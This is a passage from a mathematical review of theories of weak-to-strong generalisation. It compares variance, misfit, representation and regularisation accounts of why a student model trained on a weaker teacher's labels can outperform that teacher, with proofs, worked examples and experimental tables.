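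Noise can reverse this result. Suppose that σ² = 1 and the teacher is trained on n measured labels, while pseudo-labels remain unlimited. The teacher now has two noisy weights, and the student inherits the noise in only one of them. The student's variance is therefore lower than the teacher's by 1.09/(n − 3), which outweighs its extra bias of 0.04 as long as n is 30 or less. With 31 labels or more, the teacher is better, so whether these two models show weak-to-strong generalisation depends only on how many labels the teacher was trained on.

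Dong and colleagues acknowledge a related tension in what makes a model strong. The student benefits from a low d_s where variance dominates, but where bias dominates it benefits from a low ρ_s, which a model usually achieves with more directions. They leave a theory covering both cases, and the transition between them, to future work.

### Why more true labels can reduce the relative gain

Write D for the bracket in the student's variance, d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw). By combining the exact variances with the bound on bias, Dong and colleagues obtain a lower limit on the performance gap recovered:

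[d_w − D − (n − d_w − 1)ρ_s/σ²] / [d_w + (n − 1)ρ_w/σ²].

If both approximation errors are negligible, this is 1 − D/d_w, which does not depend on n. With many pseudo-labels, it is close to 1 − d_sw/d_w.

Their second measure, the outperforming ratio, divides the risk of the student trained directly on the n labels by the risk of the student trained on pseudo-labels. A value above 1 favours using the teacher. The lower limit here is

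[σ² d_s/(n − d_s − 1)] / [σ² D/(n − d_w − 1) + ρ_w(1 + d_w/(n − d_w − 1)) + ρ_s].

The next table applies both limits to the student with d_sw = 10 and 10,000 pseudo-labels, assuming ρ_w = 0.01 and ρ_s = 0.005.

| Measured labels, n | Performance gap recovered, at least | Outperforming ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.93 | 2.3 |
| 401 | 0.92 | 3.9 |
| 1,001 | 0.88 | 3.4 |
| 10,001 | 0.46 | 0.6 |

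The limit on the performance gap recovered falls steadily as n, the number of measured labels, grows. More labels shrink the teacher's variance, the only part of its error that the student is certain to reduce, but leave the approximation errors unchanged. At n = 10,001 the teacher's variance is 0.020, no longer much larger than its approximation error of 0.01. The assumption that ρ_w + ρ_s is far below σ² still holds, because it compares the approximation errors with the noise in a single label. The size of the gain depends on how much noise is left in the teacher after n labels.

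As the number of labels n grows, the limit on the outperforming ratio rises to a peak near n = 500 and then falls. With few labels, the teacher's 200 weights are much harder to estimate than the 100 that direct training needs. As n grows, this disadvantage shrinks and the small overlap becomes the main factor. With very many labels, the risk of direct training approaches ρ_s, whereas the risk of the student trained on pseudo-labels may also include the teacher's ρ_w.

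These numbers are guarantees, and the actual results can be better. The teacher may still help when the ratio is at least 0.6, because the student's bias may be well below its upper bound and the limit ignores the bias of direct training. The relative gain can also shrink without the predictions getting worse. The student's variance keeps falling as n grows, but the teacher and the directly trained student also improve, possibly faster.

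### Features that fade gradually

The theorem treats each direction as either present or absent. In real networks, the importance of directions declines gradually, so ridgeless regression would have to estimate weights for many directions that hardly matter. Dong and colleagues therefore extend the analysis to ridge regression, with a penalty α_w for the teacher and α_s for the student. They corrected this extension in an April 2026 revision.

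Overlap in this version is the trace of Σ_sΣ_w, the product of the two covariance matrices. To compute it, take every pair of a student direction and a teacher direction, multiply their variances by the squared cosine of the angle between them, and add up the results. Directions with little variation count for little. If all the variances are 0 or 1, the trace is d_sw. The student's variance is at most

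σ² C/(16 α_w α_s n), where C = tr(Σ_sΣ_w) + [tr(Σ_sΣ_w) + tr(Σ_s)tr(Σ_w)]/N.

In the worked example with d_sw = 10 and all variances 0 or 1, C is 12.0, close to the 11.9 in the ridgeless formula. Here too, increasing N removes only the second part.

Larger penalties reduce the variance but raise the bias, because they shrink the weights below the values needed to represent the truth. The bound on bias grows in proportion to each penalty and to the squared size of the needed weights, which are large if the truth depends on directions along which the model's features hardly vary. With the best choice of both penalties, the bound on the student's excess risk is proportional to the cube root of C/n, so halving the bound takes eight times as many measured labels or one eighth of the overlap.

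This supports the claim that less similar features lead to a better bound, but it is a weaker result than the ridgeless theorem. It gives an upper bound on the student's risk but does not prove that this risk is lower than the teacher's. The bound on bias also applies to a limit where the number of features grows in proportion to n but stays below it. If we model fine-tuning as regression, every trainable parameter supplies a feature, and large networks usually have far more parameters than there are labels.

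### How different can two good models be?

Judging by the variance formula alone, the ideal student would have d_sw = 0. It would inherit no noise from its teacher, and its variance would vanish as N grew. Dong and colleagues conclude that in this case the student recovers all of the performance gap except for a share of order d_s/N.

The paper does not consider what d_sw = 0 implies for the approximation errors, but a short calculation shows it. Let f_w and f_s be the weighted sums of the teacher's and the student's features that come closest to the truth f. By Pythagoras' theorem, ρ_w = E[f²] − E[f_w²] and ρ_s = E[f²] − E[f_s²], where E is the average over inputs. If d_sw = 0, no teacher feature is correlated with any student feature, so f_w and f_s are perpendicular parts of f, and their squared sizes cannot add up to more than E[f²]. Therefore

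ρ_w + ρ_s = 2E[f²] − (E[f_w²] + E[f_s²])
≥ 2E[f²] − E[f²] = E[f²].

A model that predicts zero for every input has excess risk E[f²]. Two models with uncorrelated features cannot both have low excess risk, because their excess risks sum to at least this amount. If one represents the target function f perfectly, the other cannot represent any of it.

Such a student learns nothing. The teacher's predictions are uncorrelated with the student's features, so the student's weights shrink to zero as the number of pseudo-labels grows. Its variance vanishes because it makes the same useless prediction regardless of the noise in the teacher's labels.

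The paper's conclusion about d_sw = 0 is still formally correct, but it applies only to very weak signals. It requires approximation errors that are small compared with the teacher's variance, and by the inequality above, E[f²] must be at least as small. In the worked example, the teacher's variance is 0.25. If E[f²] is 0.01, the student's excess risk is about 0.0125, far below the teacher's, and 0.01 of that is signal the student has failed to learn. The student beats the teacher because the teacher's predictions are less accurate than predicting zero everywhere.

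More generally, if c is the largest correlation between any weighted sum of the teacher's features and any weighted sum of the student's, the same reasoning gives

ρ_w + ρ_s ≥ (1 − c)E[f²].

If each model misses 1% of the signal, c is at least 0.98 and d_sw at least 0.96. Two adequate models must therefore nearly share one direction, the one that carries the signal. The value of c also distinguishes the two earlier cases in which d_sw was 10. If the models share ten directions, both can represent the truth. If instead forty pairs of directions are correlated at 0.5 and the rest are uncorrelated, c is 0.5, and the amounts the two models miss add up to at least half the signal. The variance formula gives the student the same score in both cases, but only in the first can the student and teacher both be adequate.

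The requirement only slightly weakens the variance account. One common direction adds σ²/(n − d_w − 1) to the student's variance, or 0.00125 in the worked example. Differences between the models help as long as they concern directions the task does not need.

The variance account also explains how a student can do better through a teacher than by direct training, although both routes use the same n measured labels. If both models can represent the truth, it must lie in the overlap of their features. The teacher discards whatever lies outside its features and the student then discards whatever lies outside its own, so the two steps narrow the search to the overlap. If the overlap consists of exactly 10 directions, regression on those alone would have a variance of 10/990, or 0.0101, but would require knowing which directions they are. The student with 10,000 pseudo-labels has a variance of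 0.0149 without that knowledge.

The earlier example of recognising a car's make needs a similar qualification. If logo and shape are each enough to identify the make, as Dong and colleagues suppose, then each predicts the other. A photograph with a BMW logo, for example, will usually show a car with a BMW's shape. Only the remaining details can be uncorrelated, such as the logo's position in the image and the angle of the roof line among cars of the same make. A student relying on logos can average away the noise tied to those details of the car's design.

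The necessary overlap also grows with the number of answers. Telling 50 makes apart takes 49 independent functions of the photograph, since ruling out 49 makes leaves only the fiftieth. If both models can represent all of these functions, d_sw is at least 49. With the sample sizes of the worked example, the floor for each function then rises from 0.00125 to 0.061. This is still well below the teacher's 0.25, but it is more than half of the 0.111 from direct training.

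## The view that the student cannot represent the teacher's errors

The variance account assumes that the teacher's labels are noisy. A second group of theorists assumes that the teacher is systematically wrong, because its features are poor or it follows a crude rule, so another teacher of the same kind would make the same mistakes. They argue that the student outperforms the teacher because the student's own representation cannot express those mistakes.

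### The misfit theorem

The central result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They freeze the student's pretrained network and let training choose from a set of functions of its features. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. The set of all weighted sums of fixed features is convex, and stays convex if we cap the size of the weights.

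Suppose that this set contains the true function f, in which case theorists call the target *realisable*. Let g be the teacher and s the function in the set with the smallest mean squared difference from g over all inputs. A student with unlimited pseudo-labels would learn s. The theorem then guarantees that

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − g‖².

The last term is the *misfit*, the squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's. The student's risk is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. The theorem holds for any teacher, whatever the source of its errors. The proof has four steps, in which ⟨a, b⟩ denotes the mean of a(x)b(x) over inputs.

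1. Expanding the square gives ‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative.
2. Move from s a fraction t of the way towards f. The new function, s + t(f − s), is a weighted average of s and f, so by convexity the student could have chosen it.
3. Since s is the closest available function to g, the move cannot bring us closer to g. Writing this out and dividing by t gives t‖f − s‖² ≥ 2⟨g − s, f − s⟩.
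4. This holds for every t between 0 and 1, however small, so ⟨g − s, f − s⟩ cannot be positive. Reversing the sign of f − s shows that the last term in step 1 cannot be negative.

The truth, the student and the teacher form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90°. If the student can use any weighted sum of its features, we can also step from the student directly away from the truth, and the same argument rules out an obtuse angle. The angle is then exactly 90°, so by Pythagoras' theorem the gain equals the misfit.

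In the earlier coin-flip example, the truth was 2u, the teacher predicted 2.3u + 0.4v, and the student, which had only u, learned 2.3u. The misfit between student and teacher is 0.16, which equals the drop in risk from 0.25 to 0.09. If we cap the student's weight at 2.1, it learns 2.1u, and the angle at the student between the truth and the teacher becomes obtuse. The misfit is then 0.20, and the risk falls by 0.24.

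### Experiments with regression

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated tasks, each a random linear function of the 16 outputs of a random five-layer network. They pretrained a two-layer network as the teacher and an eight-layer network as the student, froze both, and fitted a final linear layer on each for each of 100 new tasks. The teacher received 2,000 true labels per task and the student 2,000 pseudo-labels. The gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. Because the true labels contained no noise, these teachers have zero variance under Dong and colleagues' formula, so none of the gain can come from averaging out label noise.

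When the researchers swapped the roles of the two networks, the misfit matched the amount by which the student was *worse* than its teacher. The same happened with the original roles when they pretrained both networks on very little data, because the larger network then learned the poorer features. A large misfit therefore shows only that the student and teacher disagree. Whether the student outperforms the teacher depends on how well its features can represent the truth.

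On real data, the misfit predicted the student's improvement over its teacher less exactly. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the teachers were two-layer networks of eight different widths, all trained to predict physical properties such as solubility. Subtracting the misfit from a teacher's error gives the theorem's upper limit on the student's error, and Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the teacher with the lowest limit.

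| Dataset | Lowest limit | Student's actual error with that teacher | Lowest student error with any teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule found the best teacher on two of the three datasets, but the limit did not hold for any of the eight teachers on any dataset. Half of the limits on ESOL were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The misfit overstated the gain by between 0.04 and 0.17 on Lipop, and by between 1.1 and 3.4 on ESOL.

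### Other losses

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to every loss that is a *Bregman divergence*, which is the gap at x between a convex function and its tangent drawn at y. For the function x², this gap is x² − y² − 2y(x − y) = (x − y)², the squared difference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions is also a Bregman divergence, and it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant that depends on the task. All Bregman divergences satisfy a version of the obtuse-angle inequality.

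In classification, the student's cross-entropy is then lower than the teacher's by at least the KL divergence between their predictions. The theorem still requires a realisable target and a convex set of functions, as well as an unusual training objective. The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters, and the theorem requires the student's prediction to come first, whereas ordinary training puts the label first.

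Convexity is harder to satisfy here, because the average of two logistic regressions is generally not a logistic regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore use a student that averages the probabilities from k logistic regressions, which adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√k.

They tested this with k = 100 on four language datasets, with GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger GPT-2 models as students. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit consistently exceeded the gain, as it did for the molecules. Students trained on true labels still had a substantial loss, so the target was not realisable.

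### When the truth lies outside the student's class

For a linear student, we can calculate exactly what goes wrong. As before, P keeps the part of a function that the student can represent and Q the remainder. Li and Cai show that the gain is ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖², where e is the teacher's error and Qf is the part of the truth that the student misses. Since the misfit is ‖Qg‖² and g = f + e, this is the same as

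gain = misfit − 2⟨Qf, Qg⟩.

The correction is large if the part of the teacher's predictions that the student dropped was correct. Li and Cai give an example with three independent coin flips u, z and v, each +1 or −1. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z, and the misfit is 1.

- If the truth is 0.5u + v, the student has dropped something its teacher had right. Its risk is 4.25, compared with the teacher's 3.25.
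- If the truth is −0.5u − v, the student has dropped a mistake. Its risk is 8.25, compared with the teacher's 11.25.

The inputs, pseudo-labels and trained student are identical in the two cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether the student is more or less accurate than the teacher.

Charikar and colleagues reply that a well-pretrained student can closely approximate the truth. If its best function misses the truth by ε, their theorem still holds with an extra error term of order √ε, plus terms that vanish as N grows. But √ε can be large even when ε is small. For example, suppose the teacher's risk is 0.25, the misfit is 0.16, and the student's squared distance from its own best function is 0.09. If ε = 0.01, the extra terms in their proof add up to 0.18. This exceeds the misfit, so the theorem no longer guarantees any gain.

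Mulgund and Pabbaraju respond by replacing the truth with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels. Measured against these predictions, the gain in their experiments follows the misfit much more closely. This supports their diagnosis that realisability had failed, but it is weak evidence that students beat their teachers. For a linear student, the best achievable function is Pf. Relative to Pf, the teacher's error is Pe + Qg and the student's is Pe, so the gain equals the misfit whatever the truth is. In the first coin-flip case, the student's gain would be 1 by this measure, although the student is worse than its teacher by 1 when both are compared with the truth.

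Li and Cai propose a small set of true labels as the remedy. The only unknown in the formula is ⟨Qf, Qg⟩, which equals the mean of f(x)[g(x) − s(x)]. Averaging y[g(x) − s(x)] over the labelled inputs gives an estimate of it. The closer the gain is to zero, the more labels it takes to determine its sign.

### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) apply the same view to classifiers. They reject the usual models of label noise because a trained teacher's mistakes are fixed. They argue that the student cannot copy some of these mistakes because it gives similar answers to similar inputs.

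Their example is a teacher that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse holds, and otherwise gives no label. A student that sees only word counts can reproduce this rule exactly, in which case it learns nothing more. The teacher wrongly labels a review calling a film "an incredible waste of time" positive, but correctly labels a paraphrase with "horrible" negative. A student that treats paraphrases alike can copy the mistake only by calling both reviews positive, which means disagreeing with the teacher about the second. If mislabelled reviews have enough correctly labelled neighbours, copying the mistakes raises the training loss.

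To make this precise, take the inputs of one true class and let α be the share that the teacher mislabels. The data *expand* with constant c if any large enough set, making up a share p of the correctly labelled inputs, has neighbours that make up at least a share cp of the mislabelled ones. Suppose that the student gives the same answer throughout each neighbourhood and is right on a share p of the correctly labelled inputs. It must then also be right on at least a share cp of the mislabelled ones, so its error rate is at most

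(1 − α)(1 − p) + α(1 − cp).

With p = 1 this is α(1 − c), which is below the teacher's α. Measuring p requires true labels, so Lang and colleagues prove a limit that uses the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher, δ, instead. If R is the share of inputs on which the student is inconsistent with some neighbour, and neither δ nor R is too large, the error rate is at most

δ + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αR/(1 − 2α).

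A further version requires only that the student agree with most neighbours of most inputs.

They tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a network that gives similar features to texts with similar meanings. They used paraphrases as neighbours. The student's figures are from the worst of five training runs, and the limits come from a slightly tighter form of the theorem.

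| Reviews that the teacher labelled | Expansion c | Teacher's error | Limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory predicted an improvement on the negative reviews but not on the positive ones, and the results matched. However, c is a minimum over many sets of inputs, and Lang and colleagues searched only some of them, so its true values may be lower.

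Expansion fails when the teacher's mistakes cluster. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the teacher mislabelled every image from one hospital. If the nearest neighbours of such an image come from the same hospital, they are mislabelled too, so c is close to zero and the theorem does not guarantee that the student improves on the teacher.

### Which errors the student's main features can express

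Lang and colleagues' argument requires that the student fail to fit some of the pseudo-labels. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that large networks can fit every training label and still predict well on new inputs, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Their own theory allows for students that fit every pseudo-label and students that do not.

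They divide each model's features into a principal part, whose directions a training sample represents faithfully, and a remainder made up of many weak directions. Only what a model learns through its principal part affects its predictions on new inputs. Let y be the list of true labels for the student's N inputs. The matrix P_w turns y into the closest pattern that the teacher's principal features can produce, with some shrinkage, and P_s does the same for the student. The mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling's is then approximately

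(1/N)‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖².

The inherited error is P_s(I − P_w)y, where (I − P_w)y is the part of the truth that the teacher misses, and P_s keeps as much of it as the student can express.

In their worked example, the truth y has variance 1, and the teacher's only principal feature is √0.6·y + √0.4·ζ, where ζ is independent of y and has variance 1. The teacher learns to predict 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is −0.4y + 0.49ζ, which gives a risk of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and more training labels would not reduce that risk. The student's principal feature is y, so it inherits only the −0.4y part of the error and has a risk of 0.16.

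This student also fits the pseudo-labels almost perfectly on its training inputs, because its many weak directions can fit the 0.49ζ there. That part of the fit has no effect on new inputs. The misfit is therefore close to zero on the training inputs and 0.24 on new ones, and only the second figure equals the gain. Predicting a gain from misfit requires measuring the misfit on inputs the student has not seen.

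The matrix P_s(I − P_w) does not depend on the labels, so its largest stretching factor limits the inherited error for any task with the same inputs and the same average squared label. Xue and colleagues compared this factor with the student's actual error while changing only the teacher. The teachers were 150 small transformers on molecular tasks, 22 embedding models on language tasks, and 28 language models for a fully fine-tuned Qwen-7B student. The factor correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings.

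This supports the theory beyond frozen features, with two reservations. The researchers treated the cut-off for principal directions and the amount of shrinkage as adjustable parameters. Also, a better teacher should lower the student's error under any explanation, so the correlation does not show that students beat their teachers because of representation limits rather than averaging.

### Labels that are better than the truth

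A teacher's systematic errors can even make its labels more useful than true ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, credit this result to Ildiz and colleagues (2025), who proved it for ridgeless regression with many features and a surrogate model as the teacher.

A student can have lower average risk when trained on a teacher's wrong label than on the true one, as an example with two features and a single training example shows. Let a be +1 or −1 and b be +½ or −½, independently, and let the truth be a + b. Ridgeless regression on one true label gives an average risk of 0.40. If a teacher that ignores b instead labels the example with a, the label is always wrong by ½, but the student's average risk falls to 0.33.

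From one example, the student cannot separate the contributions of a and b. When they have opposite signs, the true label has magnitude ½, and the student assigns a weight of 0.4 to a instead of 1. With the teacher's label, that weight is always 0.8. The student does not beat its teacher, whose risk is 0.25, so this result is about beating the ceiling, not about weak-to-strong generalisation as such.

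In many models, risk falls with the number of training examples N roughly as C·N^(−γ). According to Wu and colleagues, Ildiz and colleagues found that surrogate labels can reduce the risk but cannot improve γ. Lowering C has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor, while the advantage of a higher γ would grow with N. Wu and colleagues do obtain higher exponents, but for students with a ridge penalty.

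### Where the two accounts differ

For a linear student with a realisable target and unlimited pseudo-labels, the gain is ‖Qe‖² in both accounts. Charikar and colleagues treat the error e of one trained teacher as fixed, while Dong and colleagues average over the possible label noise in the teacher's training data. This averaging turns the misfit formula into the variance formula.

In the earlier proof for Gaussian features, the noise in the teacher's predictions has d_w uncorrelated components, each with variance σ²/(n − d_w − 1). The student can represent a fraction cos²θ of each, and Qe contains the remaining fractions, which sum to d_w − d_sw.

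The average gain from label noise is therefore

E‖Qe‖² = σ²(d_w − d_sw)/(n − d_w − 1).

This is the teacher's variance minus the student's in the theorem of Dong and colleagues when N is unlimited. In the earlier worked example with d_sw = 10, the teacher's variance is 0.25 and the student's is 0.0125, so the difference is 190/800 = 0.2375.

If the teacher also has a systematic error b, which remains after averaging over label noise, its total error is b plus the noise term. The noise has mean zero, so the cross term averages to zero and the expected gain is E‖Qb‖² plus the expression above. The two accounts therefore describe separate parts of the same gain. As n grows, the part from noise falls roughly as 1/n, while the part from systematic error levels off at a value that depends on the teacher's features.

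The two accounts also appear to imply opposite criteria for choosing a teacher. In the theory of Xue and colleagues, a teacher should cover as many of the student's directions as possible, so that it misses little of what the student could have learned. In the variance formula, every direction the teacher shares with the student passes on noise. A teacher can meet both criteria if the shared directions are those that carry the signal.

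An experiment could also measure the two contributions separately by training m teachers on independently measured labels for the same n inputs and averaging their predictions. Averaging reduces the noise contribution to the student's gain to 1/m of its size and leaves the systematic contribution unchanged.

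## The view that regularisation does the work

If a student's features include all of its teacher's, the student can copy every mistake the teacher makes, and neither of the first two explanations predicts a gain. But a weight penalty, early stopping or a shortage of pseudo-labels can each prevent the student from copying the teacher completely. Such limits are commonly called *regularisation*. In the earlier coin-flip example, a cap on the student's weight raised its gain from 0.16 to 0.24. Regularisation helps if it suppresses more of the teacher's error than of what the teacher got right.

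### A penalty that corrects the teacher

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression on the same p features, with penalties α_w and α_s respectively. The features are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The true weights θ* are random with a squared norm of about 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of about 1.

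With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student minimises ‖θ − θ_w‖² + α_s‖θ‖², where θ_w are the teacher's weights. The solution is θ_w/(1 + α_s), so each of the student's predictions is the teacher's divided by 1 + α_s. This shrinkage helps if the teacher's weights are too large.

1. The teacher's excess risk is ‖θ_w − θ*‖². Shrinking θ_w slightly lowers this risk if the product θ_w·(θ_w − θ*) is positive, and raises it if the product is negative.
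2. Write S for ΦᵀΦ/n, the covariance of the features in the teacher's sample. Ridge regression gives θ_w = (S + α_w)⁻¹(Sθ* + Φᵀz/n), so the teacher's error is θ_w − θ* = (S + α_w)⁻¹(Φᵀz/n − α_wθ*).
3. Averaged over the true weights and the label noise, the product in step 1 equals (σ²p/n − α_w) times the trace of S(S + α_w)⁻², divided by p. The trace is positive, so the sign depends only on the first factor.

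The student can therefore gain only if α_w < σ²p/n. That threshold is also the penalty that minimises the teacher's own risk. More generally, Moniri and Hassani prove that, in the limit where n, N and p grow in proportion, a student never beats a teacher whose penalty is at or above the best value. They also prove that, in the same limit, if the teacher's penalty is below the best value and N exceeds p, any small enough penalty on the student produces a gain.

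For example, when n = 2p and σ² = 0.5, a ridgeless teacher has an excess risk of 0.50, all of it variance from label noise. A student with α_s = 0.5 and unlimited pseudo-labels reduces that variance to 0.22 and adds a bias of 0.11, for a total of 0.33. Training the teacher with the best ridge penalty would have lowered its risk further, to 0.28. No student in this setting can go below 0.28, however it is trained, because the best ridge estimate is the posterior mean of θ* given the n labels, and no other estimate from those labels has a lower expected squared error.

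With fewer pseudo-labels than features, the student also loses some of the signal, and the teacher has to be worse before the student can win. If g = p/N is above 1, some penalty α_s produces a gain only when

(σ²p/n − α_w)/√((1 + p/n + α_w)² − 4p/n) > 1/(4g − 1 − 4√(g² − g)).

The inequality printed in the paper is reversed, which contradicts the paper's own formula for the two risks. The version above follows from that formula. For a ridgeless teacher with n > p, the left side is the teacher's excess risk. The right side is 1/3 when N is barely below p, 0.74 when N is half of p, and close to 1 when N is very small. A student can therefore beat the teacher in the example, whose risk is 0.50, only if N is at least 89% of p.

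The NeurIPS version of Moniri and Hassani's paper adds that these limits should depend only on the means and covariances of the features, so the Gaussian assumption is probably not essential. The assumption that the truth is spread evenly over all directions matters more, because it makes a uniform penalty the best one. Moniri and Hassani drop this assumption in their second result.

There, the student's penalty may weigh some directions more heavily than others, and such a student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher. If the truth in the example above depends on only half of the directions, and the student's penalty completely suppresses the other half, the best-tuned teacher still has a risk of 0.28, but the student's risk is 0.18. The teacher's labels did not contain information about which directions matter, so the student has added it. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a strong model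 could get this information from its architecture or pretraining.

A direction with an infinite penalty is effectively missing from the student's features. In this limit, the student has few intrinsic dimensions and a small overlap with its teacher, which is the case Dong and colleagues analyse. A penalty with finite weights is an intermediate case, in which the student can represent the teacher's noise but is strongly penalised for doing so.

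### Stopping before the copy is complete

Early stopping can produce a gain even when the teacher's labels contain no noise. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can beat its teacher just by being larger, without pretraining, and that such gains have a limit. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) derive explicit formulas for the same set-up in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*.

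Both models are *random-feature networks*. Such a network has one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Each hidden neuron supplies one feature, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these features. Training adjusts only the weights in that sum. The teacher has M neurons and learns from unlimited noise-free labels, so its only error comes from the inability of M random neurons to represent the true function exactly. The student has infinitely many neurons and unlimited pseudo-labels. Its output weights start at zero, and it is trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

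Any function of the input is a sum of uncorrelated components, which an infinitely wide student learns at different speeds. The speed for component j, ψ_j, is large for smooth, simple components and small for rapidly varying ones. After training for a time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψ_j t) of the teacher's component j. As t grows, every share approaches 1, so a student trained to convergence reproduces its teacher exactly.

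To compare the student with the truth, Oliveira and Paquette average over the teacher's random neurons. Let q_j be the share of the truth's squared size that lies in component j, so that the q_j sum to 1 and predicting zero has an error of 1. An average teacher captures a fraction s_j = ψ_j/(ψ_j + ν) of component j, where ν is the number for which all the s_j add up to M. The teacher's error is then Σ q_j(1 − s_j), and the student's error at time t is the sum of

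bias = Σ q_j [1 − s_j(1 − e^(−ψ_j t))]²

and

variance = G(t) Σ q_j s_j(1 − s_j).

G(t) is the share of the teacher's random error that the student has copied by time t. It is a weighted average of (1 − e^(−ψ_k t))² over all components k, with weights ψ_k/(ψ_k + ν)², and it rises from 0 to 1 during training.

"Variance" has a different meaning here than in the theorem of Dong and colleagues. It measures how much the predictions would change if the teacher had different random neurons. Label noise plays no part, and by the theorem's definition these teachers would have no variance.

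As the student trains, its bias falls and its variance rises. For example, suppose 10 components have speed 1, 10,000 have speed 0.001, and the truth lies entirely in the 10 fast ones. A teacher with about 98 neurons captures s = 0.9 of each fast component on average, so its error is 0.1.

| Training time t | Bias | Variance | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 0.1858 | 0.0004 | 0.1862 |
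| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0.0109 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0017 | 0.0117 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0365 | 0.0465 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

By t = 10, the student has learned nearly all of the true signal that the teacher learned. It has copied only about 1% of the teacher's random error, because the other 99% is in the 10,000 slow components, which take a thousand times longer to learn. The gain depends on this difference in speed and disappears if the true signal is in the slow components, which neither the teacher nor a student stopped early would learn.

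The teacher in this example is already the best possible combination of its neurons, so, unlike in the ridge example, the student isn't correcting poor tuning. The student's advantage comes from favouring certain directions, as it did with the weighted penalty, but here this effect comes from the student's width. Many random neurons favour smooth components much more consistently than 98 neurons do.

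### Why the gain stops at the square

In the table, the student's error never falls below 0.01, the square of the teacher's 0.1. Oliveira and Paquette prove that, in their formulas, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's for any truth, type of neuron and stopping time. The variance cannot be negative and 1 − e^(−ψ_j t) cannot exceed 1, so the student's error is at least Σ q_j(1 − s_j)². Since the q_j sum to 1, this is a weighted mean of squares. The corresponding mean of the 1 − s_j is the teacher's error, and a mean of squares is never less than the square of the mean.

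The bound reflects a shortfall that all such teachers share. On average they capture only 90% of each fast component, and the pseudo-labels contain no information that would lead the student to scale the result up. Missing 10% of a component adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error. The other 0.09 of the teacher's error is scatter from its particular neurons, and stopping training at the right time removes most of it.

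The bound allows less relative improvement when the teacher is weak. If the teacher's error is 0.5, the student's is at least 0.25, so the student can at most halve the error. If the teacher's error is 0.01, the student could in principle reduce it a hundredfold. Medvedev and colleagues had proved the corresponding bound for the networks themselves, and Oliveira and Paquette show that students can reach it, up to a constant factor.

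They show this for ReLU neurons and inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, where the components are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves. A harmonic's degree measures how fast it varies. If the true function has degree two and the teacher has d³ neurons, the teacher's error shrinks as 1/d and the student's as 1/d². Their simulations with d = 8, 16 and 28 followed the formulas closely. The proof assumes that the networks' features behave like Gaussian ones.

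When the true function mixes components that are learned at different speeds, a single stopping time may not suit all of them. Oliveira and Paquette work out two cases in which a true function of degree two also has a small degree-four component.

- With d³ neurons, the teacher cannot learn degree four at all. If that part makes up a share of the truth proportional to 1/d, both the teacher's error and the best student's error are proportional to 1/d, and the student gains at most a constant factor.
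- With d⁵ neurons, the teacher learns both parts, and its error is proportional to 1/d³. If the degree-four part has a share proportional to 1/d⁵, the best student's error is proportional to 1/d⁵ instead of the 1/d⁶ that the bound allows. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also copied some of the teacher's random error.

The first case has the same problem as the representation account. A student cannot recover what the teacher never represented, unless the student already represented it.

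Choosing when to stop also requires knowing something about the truth. In the table, stopping at any time between 10 and 100 works almost equally well, but stopping at 1,000 loses 40% of the possible gain. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, large students got worse late in training. This fits the theory of early stopping, but it doesn't show that the errors those students copied late came from the teacher's limited capacity. Students would also copy errors due to label noise late if those errors too lay mostly in slow components.

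### Learning curves with a steeper slope

The gains described so far are reductions in risk at a given sample size. Wu and colleagues ask whether regularisation can also change how fast the risk falls as the teacher gets more true labels. They analyse random-feature networks with ridge penalties at both stages. In their setup, the variance of the k-th feature direction falls as k^(−a), and the squared size of the true function's component in that direction falls as another power of k.

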